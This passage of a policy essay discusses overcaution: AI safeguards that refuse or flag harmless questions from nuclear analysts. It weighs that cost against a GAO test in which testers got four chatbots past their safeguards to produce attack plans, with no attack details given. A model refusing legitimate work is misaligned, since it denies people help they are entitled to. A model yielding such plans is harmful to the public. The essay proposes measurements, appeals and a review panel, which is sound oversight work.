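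GAO did not disclose which platform did what and removed sensitive details from the public report, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged the companies' assurances but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

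One run per platform is too few to compare the platforms, but all four runs produced a plan. If every platform had the same chance of producing one, that chance would have to be at least 47% for all four to succeed even one time in 20. The safeguards were therefore not stopping determined testers most of the time, at least on these subjects and in that month.

Neither scenario was nuclear or radiological, so GAO's result is weak evidence about Anthropic's nuclear classifier. That classifier was also built to flag conversations, so it may have worked well while a model answered. A nuclear version of the test would be harder to run, because most of the people who could check the answers work for NNSA or its laboratories. GAO could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a scenario about smuggling or facility security, as Amazon's researchers did in July 2026, and by keeping the public report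 as vague as this one.

### What an auditor of dangerous answers leaves out

GAO's auditors asked chatbots only for help with attacks. They could therefore find answers that a chatbot should have withheld, but not cases where it refused a harmless question, so a chatbot that refused every question would have passed the test.

The federal testing programme has the same gap, since its purpose is to find models that are too capable. Pfluger's questions are about terrorists. Liu's memo raises the risk that officials might wrongly designate a model, but the harms it considers are a delayed release for the developer and wasted effort for the government. Overseers have good reasons for these priorities, because a successful attack is far worse than frustrating an analyst.

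After GAO's test, the four companies could point to expanded safeguards as evidence of progress, but no one could say whether the expansion had also blocked harmless questions. Suppose a company tightens its nuclear boundary so that dangerous answers fall from 10 in 100 hostile requests to 5, while refusals of analysts' questions rise from 2 in 100 to 20. An auditor who counted only dangerous answers would report that the company had halved its problem. GAO could easily count both. For each hostile scenario, it could ask each platform a hundred harmless questions on the same subject and publish the refusals next to the attack plans. This would require neither new legal power nor access to NNSA.

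### An independent set of benign prompts

A large enough set of analysts' own questions could test the classifier as well as refusals. If Anthropic ran 3,000 harmless questions through the classifier and it flagged none, the true false-positive rate for such questions would very likely be below 0.1%. Anthropic's first test could not rule out a rate as high as 3.7%. If the set had 1,000 questions each from arms control, nuclear safeguards and open-source analysis, and none were flagged, each group's rate would very likely be below about 0.3%.

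The questions would cost around $125,000, assuming a specialist paid $100 an hour spends 20 minutes writing each one and a second specialist spends five minutes checking it. Running them would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Secrecy is a small obstacle, because the question writers would work from their own published research and would never see the indicators. The organisers should keep most of the questions private, or developers might train their models on them. Anthropic should report only totals for each group, to protect the indicators.

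This would be the quickest check to set up. Anthropic would have to cooperate, but NNSA would not have to approve it. A university or a benchmark company such as Scale AI could host the questions. Its weakness is that the question writers would choose questions they consider harmless, and NNSA might disagree about some. The organisers could publish how many questions NNSA disputes.

### Error rates by type of user

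A test set cannot cover everything people ask, so Anthropic should also count mistakes in real conversations. It does not know most users' professions, but it could invite nuclear analysts to register, as it already does with biologists.

If 200 analysts registered and each had 500 nuclear conversations a year, a classifier that monitored a tenth of those conversations would check 10,000. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 100 flags, which one person could review in about 50 hours at half an hour each. Verifying the analysts might take another 200 hours. With about six weeks of one person's work, Anthropic could therefore publish a fairly precise false-positive rate for registered analysts and compare it with the rate for other users who ask about nuclear subjects. The rate for the whole profession would probably be somewhat higher, because analysts who register are likely to be better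 known and easier to verify than those who don't.

An adversary would learn very little from an annual percentage for a whole profession. Figures broken down by topic or by week would be riskier, because a sudden rise could show which subject NNSA had just added to its list. Figures for small groups would also raise a privacy problem, which Anthropic could avoid by leaving out groups of fewer than 50 people.

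De Mooy wants the federal programme to publish annual unclassified statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. Under this proposal, officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. NNSA could accept a similar duty for its part of the nuclear work and report how many models it tested and how many labels it checked. Requiring Anthropic to report would take a new law, but the company could commit to doing so in its own safety policy, where outsiders would notice if it stopped.

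### An appeal for flagged researchers

De Mooy also argues that a developer who disagrees with the government's decision about a model should receive written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to a different authority. A researcher who loses access to Claude after a mistaken flag has a similar complaint, but there is currently no known appeal route specifically for nuclear cases.

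Anthropic could notify users only when it restricts their accounts, because notices about every flag would let someone probing the classifier change one phrase at a time until the warnings stopped. The notice would give the general subject and a way to appeal, and the reviewer could restore the account without explaining which indicator caused the error. Registered analysts could also ask once a year whether the classifier had wrongly flagged any of their conversations. They would receive only a yes or no, months after the fact, which would be of little use to an impostor.

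If 100 people appealed in a year and each case took four hours, appeals would take a fifth of one employee's time. Finding a reviewer who understands the subject would be harder, because NNSA normally cannot see users' conversations. An appellant could agree to let NNSA read the disputed conversation. But some researchers would refuse to show their work to a weapons agency, especially those who criticise its policies or live abroad, so Anthropic would need another qualified reviewer for them.

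### A cleared panel

None of these checks covers NNSA's labels. To examine them, NNSA and Anthropic could appoint a panel that includes arms control and nuclear safeguards specialists from outside the agency. Its members would see the indicators and label a sample of the test prompts without knowing NNSA's answers. They would then publish how often their labels differed from NNSA's, which would not require publishing any prompts.

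Vetted panel members could see the indicators without a security clearance. They would need a clearance to read the questions and answers from NNSA's red-teaming, and the government can take many months to grant one. Eight members working 15 days a year at $1,500 a day would cost $180,000 a year. With two staff and a secure room, the panel might cost somewhat under $1 million a year, a small fraction of Liu's estimate for testing whole models.

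A clearance would have another drawback for some members, because the "no comment" policy would probably cover anyone who advised the department as a consultant. An open-source analyst who joined could then no longer freely tell a journalist whether a leaked document looked genuine, which is a large part of the job. The best-qualified analysts might well decline. NNSA could give the panel two levels. Cleared members would review the red-teaming, and uncleared members would review the labels on synthetic prompts after promising only not to publish the indicators.

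The panel could be advisory, leaving NNSA and Anthropic free to reject its recommendations. That could address an objection NNSA might raise, that outsiders would press for looser limits. If the Energy Department made the panel a federal advisory committee, the law would require a fair balance of viewpoints among its members and still allow closed meetings on classified matters. Members who thought the agency was ignoring them could go to the inspector general or a committee of Congress. People there have the power to see the indicators but have usually lacked a specific question to ask about them, which the members could provide.
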